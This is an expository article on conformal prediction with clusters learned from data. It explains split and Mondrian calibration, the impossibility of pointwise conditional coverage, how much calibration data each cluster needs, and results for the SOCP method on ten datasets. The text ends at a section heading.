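# Conformal prediction with learned clusters: error guarantees for subgroups found in the data

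## Conformal prediction and why an average guarantee can hide a failing subgroup

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses a model's output to build a prediction set, either a list of labels or an interval of numbers, that contains the true answer at a rate the user chooses beforehand. Alexander Gammerman, Vladimir Vovk and their research group developed the method in the 1990s. It works with any predictive model, from a linear regression to a neural network, and needs no assumption about the shape of the data's distribution.

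Bellotti and Zhao (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI*, give the example of a patient who has one of four diseases, A to D. An ordinary classifier might output B. A conformal predictor set to 95% might return {B, D}, so the doctor knows that further tests have to distinguish B from D. At 100%, it returns {A, B, C, D}, which always contains the right disease but doesn't help the doctor narrow the diagnosis. Any report of coverage, the rate at which the sets contain the truth, therefore needs to include the size of the sets.

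The rate is an average over the whole population, so it can hide a much higher error rate in one subgroup. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, imagines a predictor with a 5% error rate that is wrong for 10% of men and for no women, so the 5% describes neither group. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, describe a doctor who gives each patient a 95% interval for the fall in blood pressure after taking a drug. The intervals could miss for every patient under 25, and the 95% would still hold if coverage among older patients were high enough to compensate. The failing group may also be the one that matters most. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, point out that in drug discovery, prediction sets for how strongly a compound binds can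 reach their overall rate while understating the uncertainty for the most promising compounds.

Someone could name the group at risk in these examples, but often nobody can, because the model errs on some combination of features that no one thought to check. One approach is to let a clustering algorithm find the groups and then calibrate separately within each one. Whether this gives a true error guarantee for each group depends on the argument that makes conformal prediction work.

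### Split conformal prediction, step by step

The version in most common use, split conformal prediction, keeps the data for training apart from the data for calibration.

1. Train a model on one part of the data and choose a nonconformity score ("score" for short), a number s(x, y) for how badly a candidate answer y fits the model's prediction at input x. For numerical answers the usual choice is the absolute error, |y − f(x)|.
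2. Take n labelled cases that played no part in training. They form the calibration set. Compute the score of each one.
3. Choose the miscoverage level α, the error rate to allow. Sort the n scores and take the ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉-th smallest as the threshold, where the brackets mean rounding up.
4. For a new input, return every candidate answer whose score is at or below the threshold. With the absolute error this is an interval: the model's prediction, plus or minus the threshold.

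With 99 calibration cases and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. With nine cases, it is the largest score. With eight, it would be the ninth smallest score, which does not exist, so by convention the threshold is infinite and the prediction set contains every possible answer.

The guarantee rests on exchangeability, the assumption that reordering the calibration cases and the new case would not change their joint distribution. Random sampling from one population ensures this, but a change in the population between calibration and use can break it. Training fixes the score function before calibration begins, so the n calibration scores and the score of the new case's true answer are also exchangeable. If there are no ties, the new score is equally likely to have any of the n + 1 ranks. The prediction set contains the true answer exactly when the new score is among the k smallest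 of the n + 1 scores, where k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉. This happens with probability k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α.

With 99 calibration scores, the probability is 90/100, exactly the target. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) shows that without ties, the coverage is at most 1/(n + 1) above the target. Ties can only increase the coverage.

This argument does not depend on the quality of the model. A poor model produces large scores, which lead to a high threshold and wide sets, but the coverage guarantee still holds. The guarantee is for marginal coverage, an average over every case that might arrive and every calibration set that might have been drawn. The coverage from one particular calibration set can therefore be somewhat above or below the target.

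### A worked example with two regions

Suppose a model's errors follow a normal distribution centred on zero. For 80% of cases the standard deviation is 1. For the remaining 20%, the hard cases, it is 3. The user wants 90% coverage and has so many calibration cases that sampling noise is negligible. Split conformal prediction then settles on the threshold q that solves

0.8 · P(|Z| ≤ q) + 0.2 · P(|Z| ≤ q/3) = 0.9,

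where Z is a standard normal variable. The solution is about 2.37. Intervals of that half-width cover 98% of the easy cases and 57% of the hard ones. The weighted average is 90%, so the guarantee holds to the letter. Out of every 100 predictions about ten miss, and between eight and nine of those ten fall on the hard fifth of the population.

| Calibration | Threshold, easy / hard | Coverage, easy | Coverage, hard | Average interval width |
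|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, 90% target | 2.37 / 2.37 | 98% | 57% | 4.7 |
| Separate, 90% target | 1.64 / 4.93 | 90% | 90% | 4.6 |
| Pooled, 98% target | 4.93 / 4.93 | over 99.9% | 90% | 9.9 |

Using a separate threshold for each group fixes the problem. Here it also makes the average interval slightly narrower, because the easy cases no longer get wider intervals than they need. A single threshold can cover enough of the hard cases only by rising for everyone. At a 98% target it does, and the easy cases get intervals three times as wide as their own errors require. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026), an audit of predictions in Alzheimer's disease, found the same trade-off in patient data, where making a pooled band wide enough for the hard subgroup widened it for every patient.

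Measured gaps can be much smaller than the one in this example. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) reports coverage for twelve groups defined by race and education, using XGBoost, a tree-based model, and pooled calibration with a 90% target. Average coverage over 100 random splits of the data ranged from 86.7% for college-educated Black respondents to 92.3% for respondents in the "Asian/Other" category with some college. But people chose these categories, and a model may fail on quite different groups. A category with respectable coverage can also contain both easy and hard cases.

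### Calibration within groups fixed in advance

The repair in the second row of the table can be used whenever the groups can be specified beforehand. A rule fixed before calibration assigns every case to one of K groups. The threshold for group k is the ⌈(1 − α)(n_k + 1)⌉-th smallest score among its n_k calibration cases. According to the review *Conformal Prediction* (2020), Vovk and colleagues named this method Mondrian conformal prediction, after the painter of rectangular grids.

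The rank argument applies almost unchanged within group k. Shuffling the group's cases, including the new one, changes neither the group's membership nor the joint distribution, so these cases are still exchangeable. The new score is therefore equally likely to have any of the n_k + 1 ranks, and coverage within the group is at least 1 − α for any sample size and any distribution.

Groups can depend on the answer as well as the input. In handwriting recognition, a 5 is harder to read than a 0, so a 95% predictor calibrated on all digits together will probably miss clearly more than 5% of the fives. If each digit forms its own group, the method compares the candidate answer "5" only with calibration cases that were fives, and does the same for every other digit. It doesn't need the true digit of the new case, because it tries each candidate in turn.

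Mondrian conformal prediction needs calibration data from every group, with at least nine cases per group for a finite threshold at a 90% target and nineteen at 95%. Its groups also cannot overlap, so a patient who is a woman, over 65 and diabetic cannot belong to a separate group for each trait. Gibbs and colleagues built a method that allows overlap. If the user specifies m groups, the version without randomisation keeps the coverage of each group G between 1 − α and 1 − α + m/((n + 1)·P(G)), where P(G) is the group's share of the population. The possible excess coverage therefore grows with the number of groups and is largest for the smallest group.

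For learned clusters, the most important detail of Vovk's theorem on group calibration is that the rule for sorting cases into categories may depend on the data that trained the model. An algorithm can therefore find the boundaries in the training data, and they still count as fixed in advance. The proof fails when the boundaries depend on the calibration cases, unless the new case influences them in exactly the same way as each calibration case.

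### Why no method can cover every individual

If we kept dividing the data into smaller groups, each case would eventually have a group to itself. The target would then be pointwise conditional coverage, which means a coverage probability of at least 1 − α at every input value. No useful method has all three of the properties that Gibbs and colleagues list as desirable for a prediction set: no assumptions about the data, validity at any sample size, and pointwise conditional coverage.

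Zhang and Candès (2026), in *Posterior Conformal Prediction*, use an election forecast to explain why a guarantee at every input value requires an assumption. The cases are counties, and their features include enough continuous measurements that no two counties agree on all of them. The guarantee would therefore have to hold for Santa Clara County alone. But there is only one Santa Clara County, and its votes are what must be predicted. Results from other counties help predict them only if similar counties vote in similar ways, which is an assumption.

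Vovk (2012) proved this intuition formally, as did Lei and Wasserman (2012) in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands*. Suppose a method achieves pointwise conditional coverage for every possible distribution, and no single input value has positive probability. For a numerical answer, the prediction set then has infinite length with probability at least 1 − α. For classification, each label is in the set with probability at least 1 − α, so with ten labels and a 90% target the set contains at least nine of them on average. A random procedure that ignores the data and returns every answer with probability 1 − α, and none otherwise, would do equally well.

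Angelopoulos and colleagues prove this by taking any input x and any answer y, however absurd, and altering the true distribution slightly so that a case is exactly (x, y) with probability ε. Under the altered distribution, x does occur and its answer is always y, so a method that is valid everywhere must include y in its set at x with probability at least 1 − α. A sample of n cases is unaffected by the alteration with probability at least 1 − nε, so the method must also include y under the original distribution with probability at least 1 − α − nε. Letting ε shrink to zero raises this bound to 1 − α. Since y was arbitrary, the same bound holds for every answer.

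A method that guards against hidden spikes everywhere has to return useless sets even on smooth, well-behaved data, because no finite sample can rule out a spike. This result still stands. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) restates it for continuous features, and *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) lists only partial ways around it, such as conditioning on groups or labels.

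Barber and colleagues asked whether the problem remains under a weaker target, where a method must reach 1 − α coverage in every subgroup that makes up at least a share δ of the population. A crude way to meet this target is to run ordinary split conformal prediction at a miscoverage level of αδ. With α = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, everyone gets 99.5% prediction sets. Only 0.5% of predictions then miss, so even if all the misses fall in a single tenth of the population, that tenth still has 95% coverage. In the last row of the table above, for example, a 90% target for a fifth of the population requires 98% coverage overall (1 − 0.1 × 0.2).

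They proved that when features are continuous, any method that meets the modest target has an average length at least roughly as large as the crude solution would give someone who knew the true distribution. This happens because the target covers every subgroup of a given size. Some of those subgroups consist of exactly the cases whose answers turned out to be surprising, picked out after the fact by their inputs. To protect those subgroups, a method has to include surprising answers for everyone.

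One can avoid this problem by protecting fewer subgroups. A fixed partition works, as the Mondrian argument shows, and so do somewhat richer collections. Barber and colleagues measure richness by VC dimension, the largest number of points that the subgroups can divide up in every possible way. If a slightly stricter version of that number reaches 2n + 2, the crude solution is again about the best available. If the VC dimension is far below δn/log²n, a modified form of split conformal prediction comes close to the best intervals of its type. How finely one can divide a population therefore depends on the number of cases.

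### Learned clusters as a compromise

Clusters lie between these extremes. Cluster-conditional coverage is coverage among the new cases that fall in a given cluster. With only one cluster, it equals marginal coverage. If each cluster contains a single input value, it becomes pointwise conditional coverage, to which the impossibility theorem applies. Lei and Wasserman observed of partitions in general that a guarantee is possible between these extremes because each cell has positive probability, so cases in it recur. Zhang and Candès informally describe their aim as validity for counties of the same type as Santa Clara, and they learn the types from the data.

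Types are most useful where the model's errors differ, so an algorithm can look for them there. In the worked example, that would mean finding the hard fifth without being told about it. The algorithm may not succeed, and a guarantee for each cluster protects people only to the extent that the clusters match the differences in error. If the clustering splits the population along an irrelevant feature, each cluster contains the same mixture of easy and hard cases. Every cluster then has 90% coverage, but coverage for the hard cases stays at 57%.

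### Four tests of an honest guarantee

A claim of "90% coverage in each cluster" can mean several things, some of them of little use. Anyone who makes the claim should be able to answer four questions.

The meaning of a subgroup guarantee depends on the event it conditions on. Most simply, the event is that the new case falls inside a region with known boundaries. The main theorem of Zhang and Candès instead conditions on a randomised summary of how strongly a case belongs to each cluster, which gives a different guarantee from coverage inside a region. A guarantee can also condition on a case's "true" but unobservable type, but then nobody can identify the cases it applies to. Average coverage over clusters does not guarantee coverage in any one of them.

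Using the calibration data to find the clusters can also break the guarantee within them. If an algorithm inspects the calibration scores and draws a boundary around a region where they happen to be low, the threshold inside will be low too. A new case falls in the region because of its features, whatever its score, so its score will tend to rank high among the calibration scores there, and coverage in the region will fall short of the target. Even simple selection can do harm. Angelopoulos and colleagues pose a problem in which someone keeps whichever of two models has the lower error on the calibration set, and that single choice is enough to void even the marginal guarantee. A sound method either finds its clusters on separate data, which leaves a smaller calibration set, or corrects for the reuse.

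Many coverage guarantees are weak when samples are small. Some promise the right coverage only in the limit of infinite data, and under smoothness conditions that a user cannot check. The Mondrian guarantee holds at any sample size, but only as an average over calibration sets, so a small group's coverage can be far from the target with a particular calibration set. In *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data*, calibrating each group separately raised coverage for college-educated Black respondents from 86.7% to 92.5%. It also raised coverage in groups that were already above the target, and the overall spread between groups widened. The paper attributes this to small cells, where a threshold based on few observations is too sensitive to their peculiarities.

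High coverage can simply reflect large prediction sets. The impossibility results show that a method can meet the coverage target in every subgroup by returning sets that contain nearly every possible answer. Small clusters produce the same effect unintentionally. At a 90% target, a cluster with eight calibration cases has an infinite threshold, so its sets contain every possible answer and an audit would find perfect coverage.

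## How many calibration cases each cluster needs

### The smallest usable cluster

The highest finite threshold a cluster can have is the largest of its n calibration scores, and a new case exceeds it with probability 1/(n + 1). With eight calibration cases this is 1/9, or about 11%. A 90% target allows only a 10% error rate, so the cluster gets an infinite threshold.

A finite threshold therefore requires 1/(n + 1) ≤ α, or equivalently n ≥ (1 − α)/α (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024, *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*). The minimum is 9 cases at α = 0.10, 19 at α = 0.05 and 99 at α = 0.01. Each cluster must meet this minimum separately, so 1,000 calibration cases can support at most ten clusters at α = 0.01.

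In practice the total has to be larger, because the number of calibration cases in each cluster varies by chance. A cluster that makes up 1% of the population gets ten of 1,000 calibration cases on average, but about one time in three it gets fewer than nine. For it to have a 95% chance of getting at least nine, the total must be about 1,450.

Meeting the minimum exactly is still risky. With nine cases and a 90% target, the threshold is the cluster's largest score, so a single unusual case sets the width of every interval in the cluster.

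### The coverage from one calibration set

Realised coverage is the coverage that a group gets from the calibration set actually drawn. Its distribution has an exact form, which Vovk linked to the classical theory of tolerance regions. Angelopoulos and colleagues give a short proof. Let F(s) be the share of the population whose score is at most s, and suppose the scores are continuous, so there are no ties. The threshold is the l-th smallest of the n calibration scores, where l = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉, and realised coverage is the value of F at that threshold. Applying F to the calibration scores gives n independent random numbers, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Realised coverage is the l-th smallest of these, so it follows a Beta(l, n + 1 − l) distribution, with mean l/(n + 1) and variance l(n + 1 − l)/((n + 1)²(n + 2)).

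The model and the shape of its errors have dropped out, so the same numbers apply to every continuous score. At α = 0.10 they are:

| Calibration cases | Mean realised coverage | Standard deviation | Chance of less than 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.900 | 0.090 | 23% |
| 20 | 0.905 | 0.063 | 18% |
| 50 | 0.902 | 0.041 | 11% |
| 100 | 0.901 | 0.030 | 5.5% |
| 200 | 0.900 | 0.021 | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.900 | 0.009 | under 0.01% |

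The mean hardly changes with the number of calibration cases, n, which is why the usual guarantee holds at any sample size. The spread shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many cases.

The Beta law requires the cases to be independent draws from one population, a stronger assumption than the average guarantee needs, because under exchangeability alone the calibration scores may not settle around the population's true quantiles. The law also requires separate training and calibration data. Full conformal prediction, an older version of the method, uses all the data for both purposes. For continuous inputs, Angelopoulos and colleagues construct a contrived score that gives full conformal prediction zero realised coverage in close to a share α of large samples. The average guarantee still holds, but nearly all the errors fall on users who drew one of those samples.

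The number of cases needed depends on how much variation in coverage the user will accept. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) recommends about 1,000 for most purposes. *Conformal inference for cell type annotation with graph-structured constraints* (2024) recommends the same number, because about 96% of the Beta distribution of coverage then lies between 0.88 and 0.92. Both recommendations are for a single calibration set, so applying them to each of 20 clusters would require about 20,000 labelled cases. For separate categories, Vovk advises that a typical one should have at least about 100 cases. At that size, roughly one category in eighteen has realised coverage below 85% when the target is 90%.

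Even with 1,000 calibration cases, the error rate varies noticeably. Vovk calibrated a spam filter on 999 messages with a 5% error target and repeated the experiment with eight random seeds. The error rate on 1,000 test messages ranged from 4.1% to 7.7%. Some of that variation comes from the test sets, which add about as much sampling noise as the calibration sets.

### Dividing a fixed number of cases among clusters

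Suppose that 1,000 calibration cases fall into 20 clusters of 50. The clusters share no cases, so their realised coverages are 20 independent draws from a Beta(46, 5) distribution. Each cluster has a 3.4% chance of coverage below 0.816, so the chance that all 20 exceed that value is 0.966^20, or about one half. In half of all calibrations, therefore, at least one cluster has coverage below about 82%. The chance that at least one falls below 85% is 91%, and the chance that at least one falls below 80% is 31%.

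Each cluster's 90% guarantee still holds, but it applies to a cluster chosen before the calibration set is known, so it doesn't cover whichever cluster turns out to be the worst. The user needs separate test cases to identify that cluster, because the calibration data don't show which one it is.

The same calculation for other ways of dividing the 1,000 cases shows how the noise grows:

| Clusters | Cases in each | Standard deviation of realised coverage | Median coverage of the worst cluster |
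|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.009 | 90.0% |
| 2 | 500 | 0.013 | 89.3% |
| 5 | 200 | 0.021 | 87.6% |
| 10 | 100 | 0.030 | 85.4% |
| 20 | 50 | 0.041 | 81.6% |
| 50 | 20 | 0.063 | 72.5% |

For K equal clusters and N cases in total, the standard deviation is roughly √(α(1 − α)K/N), so quadrupling the number of clusters doubles the noise in each threshold.

Using more clusters makes the cases within each one more alike, and this benefit can be much larger than the added noise. In the earlier example with an easy and a hard region, a pooled threshold covered only 57% of the hard cases. With 1,000 calibration cases, about 200 are hard. Giving them their own threshold raises their average coverage to 90%, with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points. Dividing those 200 into four clusters of 50 would double the standard deviation to about 4 points and gain nothing, since the cases are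 all equally hard. A split is worth making when it removes a difference in coverage larger than the noise it adds. If the algorithm finds the largest differences first, this favours using few clusters.

Stopping early can leave coverage uneven inside a cluster. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* derives a limit on this unevenness from Markov's inequality, which bounds how often a quantity can be far above its average. If average coverage is 1 − α, at least a share 1 − δ of inputs must have coverage of 1 − α/δ or more. With average coverage of 90%, for example, at least four fifths of inputs have coverage of 50% or more, and the remaining fifth has no guarantee. This limit is weak, but real coverage can come close to it, as the hard fifth at 57% shows.

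Instead of using clusters, some methods calibrate separately for each new case, giving more weight to the calibration cases near it. *Stable Localized Conformal Prediction via Transduction* (2026) finds that these methods also rely on small effective samples, which makes their prediction sets highly sensitive to the calibration set drawn. A user with small clusters can reduce this noise by merging neighbouring clusters or collecting more labels.

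### The critique from medicine

In *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (December 2025), Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues argue that the standard guarantee is misleading in clinics. The guarantee is promoted as holding for calibration sets of any size, but it is an average over calibration sets. That average describes a hospital that collects a fresh set before each round of predictions, which they consider infeasible. A real hospital calibrates once, or rarely, and applies the same threshold to every later patient, so an unlucky calibration set affects all of them. Expert labels are scarce in medicine, and the researchers worry that clinicians who hear that size doesn't matter will settle for too few labeled cases.

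Their demonstration uses microscope images of colon tissue, which a model sorts into nine tissue types. They trained the model on 10,000 images, calibrated it on many separate sets of 10, 50 or 200 images, and measured the coverage each set produced on held-out images. Average coverage was above the 90% target at every size, but 19% of the ten-image sets gave coverage below 85%. This shortfall disappeared only at 200 images.

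The Beta law predicts almost exactly this result. With ten cases the threshold is the largest score, and coverage is below 85% only if all ten scores fall in the lowest 85% of the population, which has probability 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the law describes real images. Kladny and colleagues accept the mathematics as valid but rightly object to how people use it. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) likewise calls it a nontrivial limitation that the guarantee is an average over calibration sets.

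Learned clusters make the problem easier to overlook. A hospital with 1,000 labelled cases has plenty by the standard of this experiment, but if an algorithm sorts them into 20 clusters, each cluster's threshold is calculated from only about 50.

Kladny and colleagues are less convincing when they argue that the existing guarantees for a single calibration set become meaningful only when the set is very large. In *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025) calculate that with 100 cases and a 90% target, about 10% of predictors have realised coverage below 86%. The user can therefore be 90% confident that coverage is at least 86%, or at least 79% with ten cases. The 86% guarantee would be useful for many purposes, and 100 cases is not a very large set.

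### Guarantees for the calibration set actually drawn

The remedy is to require realised coverage of at least 1 − α with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set. The user chooses both numbers, for example 90% coverage with 90% confidence. Kladny and colleagues exempt several methods built on guarantees of this kind from their criticism, including risk-controlling prediction sets.

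Split conformal prediction can meet the stronger requirement by aiming for higher coverage than the user needs. Vovk's simplest recipe subtracts √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) from the miscoverage level. It is easy to compute but requires more calibration cases than necessary. For 90% coverage with 90% confidence, it needs at least 135 cases to give a finite threshold.

Zwart (2026), in *Conformal Tradeoffs*, uses the Beta law directly. The method goes through the ranked calibration scores and takes the smallest one whose realised coverage is at least 1 − α with the required confidence. If even the largest score falls short, no finite threshold will do. Since the largest of n scores gives coverage below 1 − α with probability (1 − α)ⁿ, this probability must be no more than δ. The minimum cluster sizes are then two to three times those for the average guarantee:

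| Target coverage | Average guarantee | With 90% confidence | With 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 22 | 29 |
| 95% | 19 | 45 | 59 |
| 99% | 99 | 230 | 299 |

Zwart tested the correction on a million simulated calibration sets of each size, with a target of 90% coverage at 90% confidence. With 50 cases, ordinary split conformal prediction has a 43% chance of realised coverage below 90%, and the correction reduces this chance to 3%. With 100 cases, the correction reduces it from 45% to 6%. These failure rates are below the permitted 10% because the threshold has to be one of the calibration scores, and using the next lower score would have led to failure too often.

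The corrected method achieves these results by making prediction sets wider. Its target for average coverage is 96% with 50 calibration cases and 94% with 100. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the intervals are about 25% and 15% wider, respectively, than ordinary 90% intervals. With 1,000 cases, they are only about 4% wider. In Zwart's simulation, the target was still 93% with 500 calibration cases because the simulation measured coverage on batches of 100 future cases, and more calibration data can't remove the sampling noise within a batch.

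Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues propose essentially the same correction for engineering models, where a costly data set may contain few measurements from one region of an aircraft. They accept that the wider intervals may be less informative and suggest lowering either the minimum coverage or the confidence if the intervals become too wide to use.

With many clusters, the user also has to decide whether the confidence applies to each cluster or to all of them together. For 20 clusters of 50 cases, Zwart's correction leaves each cluster a 3.4% chance of falling short of 90% coverage, so there is about a 50% chance that at least one does. To be 90% confident that all 20 reach 90% coverage, the user has to set each cluster's threshold at its largest score. Average coverage is then 98%, and with normally distributed errors the intervals are about 40% wider than ordinary ones. If the same 1,000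 cases form five clusters of 200, each threshold can be the cluster's twelfth-largest score, which gives average coverage of 94% and intervals about 14% wider than ordinary ones.

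## Clusters drawn from the inputs before calibration

The simplest way to give learned clusters a valid error guarantee is to find them before using the calibration set. The user runs a clustering algorithm on the training inputs, or on their embeddings (the lists of numbers a neural network uses to represent them), and fixes the rule that assigns a case to a cluster. The user then applies that rule to the calibration cases and computes a separate threshold for each cluster.

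K-means is a standard choice and requires no labels. It starts from K centres, assigns each training case to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its cases, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. The final centres define the assignment rule, which places each new case in the cluster with the nearest centre.

### Why the guarantee holds even for meaningless clusters

The rank argument for groups named in advance also works for these clusters. *Self-Organized Conformal Prediction* (Berthier, Shokry and colleagues, 2026) gives the proof for independent draws from one population. The assignment rule uses only each case's own input, so once we fix which calibration cases fall in a cluster, those cases and a new case in the same cluster are independent draws from that part of the population. The rank argument then gives coverage of at least 1 − α. This holds whichever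 calibration cases fall in the cluster, so it also holds on average over them.

The guarantee has no error term, but coverage can exceed the target by more in small clusters than in large ones. In *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data*, the upper limit is 93.0% for the smallest group, with 32 calibration cases, and 90.3% for the largest, with 355. (The paper calls these figures floors, but they are ceilings.)

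The proof doesn't depend on what the clusters mean. A hospital could group patients by the last digit of a randomly assigned record number, and each of the ten groups would have at least 90% coverage. But as Angelopoulos and colleagues note, when scores have similar distributions in every group, the separate thresholds are close to the pooled one.

The guarantee extends to any combination of whole clusters, but not to a subgroup that includes only part of a cluster. If patients with kidney disease make up a tenth of every cluster, the intervals could miss the true outcome for all of them while every cluster has 90% coverage. A user who can specify such a subgroup can protect it with a method for overlapping groups, such as the one in *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025), which treats a partition into clusters as a special case.

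### Borrowing cases from neighbouring clusters

Small clusters give noisy or infinite thresholds, so Self-Organized Conformal Prediction (SOCP), a method by Berthier and colleagues, can add calibration cases from similar clusters. It replaces k-means with a self-organizing map, a rectangular grid in which each cell has a prototype, or point in the input space. Each training input moves the nearest prototype towards it and also moves that prototype's neighbours on the grid, but less strongly, so adjacent cells tend to contain similar inputs. Each cell is a cluster, and SOCP has three ways of choosing each cluster's calibration cases.

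The **one-cell** method sets the threshold using only calibration cases from the new case's own cell. The proof above applies unchanged, but a fine map can leave some cells with too few calibration cases for a finite threshold. With 3,096 calibration cases on California house prices, a 4 × 4 map produced finite thresholds for all test cases, while a 20 × 20 map produced infinite thresholds for 35.2% of them.

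With a **fixed neighbourhood**, the threshold for a cell uses all calibration cases within a set number of steps on the grid. At a radius of two steps, a cell in the middle of the map draws on a block of 25 cells. The block is a group fixed in advance, so its threshold covers at least 90% of the new cases that fall in the block. But the method applies that threshold only to the central cell, because each of the other cells gets a threshold from its own block. The exact guarantee for the block therefore doesn't apply to the central cell on its own.

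Coverage in the central cell depends on how much its scores differ from its neighbours' scores. The proof measures this with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance, the largest vertical gap between two cumulative distribution curves. Let F_k(t) be the share of cases in cell k with scores of at most t. The curve for the whole block is the weighted average of its cells' curves, so at any threshold it differs from F_k by at most

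ε_k = Σ_j w_j · KS(F_k, F_j),

where w_j is cell j's share of the block. Coverage in cell k is therefore at least 1 − α − ε_k.

Suppose a block has five equally common cells, four with the easy cases of the earlier example (errors with a standard deviation of 1) and one with the hard cases (a standard deviation of 3). The KS distance between the two kinds of cell is 0.48. For the hard cell, ε is 0.8 × 0.48, or 0.39, so the bound guarantees only 51% coverage. The cell's actual coverage under the pooled threshold is 57%. For an easy cell, the bound is 80% and actual coverage is 98%.

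The same term, averaged over the map, also weakens the marginal guarantee, which ordinary split conformal prediction provides without this loss. In the experiments, average coverage on the eight larger datasets still stayed within 0.8 percentage points of the 90% target.

The bound is weaker for individual cells. On a dataset of protein structures, the estimated ε for the median cell was 0.21, which would guarantee only 69% coverage. Some of that is noise, since cells there average about 76 calibration cases, and chance alone produces KS distances of around 0.1 at that size. Noise is a less plausible explanation for two of the image datasets, where the median distance between a cell's scores and its block's scores was 0.43 (CIFAR-10) and 0.48 (MNIST). On MNIST, the median distance was 0.64 for cells with coverage below 90% and 0.42 for the rest.

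**An enlarged neighbourhood.** If blocks are still too small, the method adds the cells with the nearest prototypes. Every block gets the same number of extra cells, the smallest number expected to give each block at least 19 calibration cases. At a 90% target, 19 is the smallest number of cases for which the threshold is not the largest score. This estimate uses only the training inputs and the planned size of the calibration set, so the blocks are still fixed before calibration and both guarantees still hold.

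Berthier and colleagues tested this rule on their two smallest datasets, which cover concrete strength and car fuel economy. With only 20 calibration cases, fixed neighbourhoods gave infinite thresholds for 90.1% of the concrete cases and 83.2% of the cars. The enlargement rule removed every infinite threshold, but only by pooling all 20 cases, which is ordinary split conformal prediction. With all 154 calibration cases for concrete, the rule added only about two cells per block, down from 26.

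### What the map gained on ten datasets

The main experiment compared SOCP with a single pooled threshold on ten public datasets, with a 90% coverage target and ten random seeds. Berthier and colleagues measured the coverage gap as a size-weighted average over 25 separate k-means clusters, to avoid judging the method on its own map. The gap fell on all ten datasets, by 14.8% on average, and the prediction sets grew by 3.0%.

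In absolute terms, the average gap fell from about 6.0 to 5.4 percentage points. Five of the ten reductions were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. On the concrete and car data, the gap fell in only four of the ten seeds, and the intervals for concrete became 12.7% wider. Some of the remaining gap is sampling noise in the audit, especially for the car data, where 60 test cases fall into 25 clusters.

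A smaller average gap doesn't necessarily mean much better coverage in the worst-covered regions. In one run on Covertype, a dataset of forest types, the method raised coverage in one cell from 83.6% to 91.4% by enlarging its sets from 1.24 to 1.61 labels. In another cell, it lowered coverage from 94.3% to 89.8% with smaller sets. Of the total reduction in the gap of 0.49 points, 0.31 came from lowering coverage that had been too high. In a run on the protein data, ten cells had coverage below 80% with the pooled threshold, and SOCP raised their average coverage only from 75.7% to 78.9%.

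One reason for the modest gains may be that the neighbourhoods cover so much of the map. The map for California house prices has 56 cells, so a block of 25 covers nearly half of it. Berthier and colleagues tried 24 combinations of map size and radius on these data, and 18 of them gave no infinite thresholds. Fifteen of the 18 had a smaller gap than the pooled threshold's 3.50 points, and none exceeded it by more than 0.02. The configuration used in the main experiment had a gap of 3.15. The smallest gap, 2.32, came from a finer 14 × 14 map with a radius of one, where a block has at most nine of the 196 cells, or around 140 calibration cases. This is a single dataset, and the researchers draw no general rule from it.

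Plain k-means calibration is a strong competitor. For each dataset, Berthier and colleagues chose between 5 and 30 clusters by how well they separated the inputs, and calibrated within each one without any borrowing. These are the results for the eight larger datasets:

| Dataset | Gap, pooled | Gap, SOCP | Gap, k-means | Change in size, SOCP | Change in size, k-means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bike rentals | 5.46 | 4.75 | 4.25 | +1.8% | +3.5% |
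| Protein structure | 3.14 | 2.33 | 2.83 | +0.4% | some infinite |
| California housing | 3.50 | 3.15 | 3.43 | −2.2% | some infinite |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.93 | 4.54 | 1.76 | +2.8% | +14.8% |
| MNIST | 8.28 | 6.84 | 2.48 | +1.1% | +1.1% |
| Covertype | 2.79 | 1.95 | 1.66 | +1.7% | +4.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 3.22 | 2.58 | 1.65 | +2.9% | +7.5% |
| ImageNet | 5.70 | 4.56 | 4.41 | +7.4% | +19.6% |

K-means had the smaller gap on all five classification datasets, but its sets were usually noticeably larger. The audit probably favours k-means, which also drew the audit clusters from the same representation. This can't fully explain the result, because k-means did worse than SOCP on two of the three regression datasets under the same kind of audit. K-means gave infinite intervals in at most 0.05% of cases on those datasets. On the two smallest datasets, it gave them in 16.6% of cases for concrete and 28.5%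 for cars, compared with 0.2% and 10.2% for SOCP with fixed neighbourhoods.

In the MNIST row, the gap mostly reflects which regions receive empty prediction sets. The classifier labels 99.4% of the digits correctly, so coverage can fall to 90% only if about one image in ten gets an empty set.

A better score can reduce the gap more than better regions can. With the plain absolute error as the score, SOCP reduced the gap on bike rentals from 5.46 to 4.75 points. Dividing that error by an estimate of the typical error at each input reduced the gap to 3.17 points with a single pooled threshold. Adding SOCP to this score raised the gap slightly, to 3.24. Across five scores per dataset, SOCP lowered the gap in 43 of 50 comparisons. The seven increases were small and occurred where the pooled gap was already low for that dataset. Users with little calibration data may therefore benefit from improving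 the score before dividing the population, since this keeps all the calibration cases in one pool.

### Using clusters to change the probabilities instead

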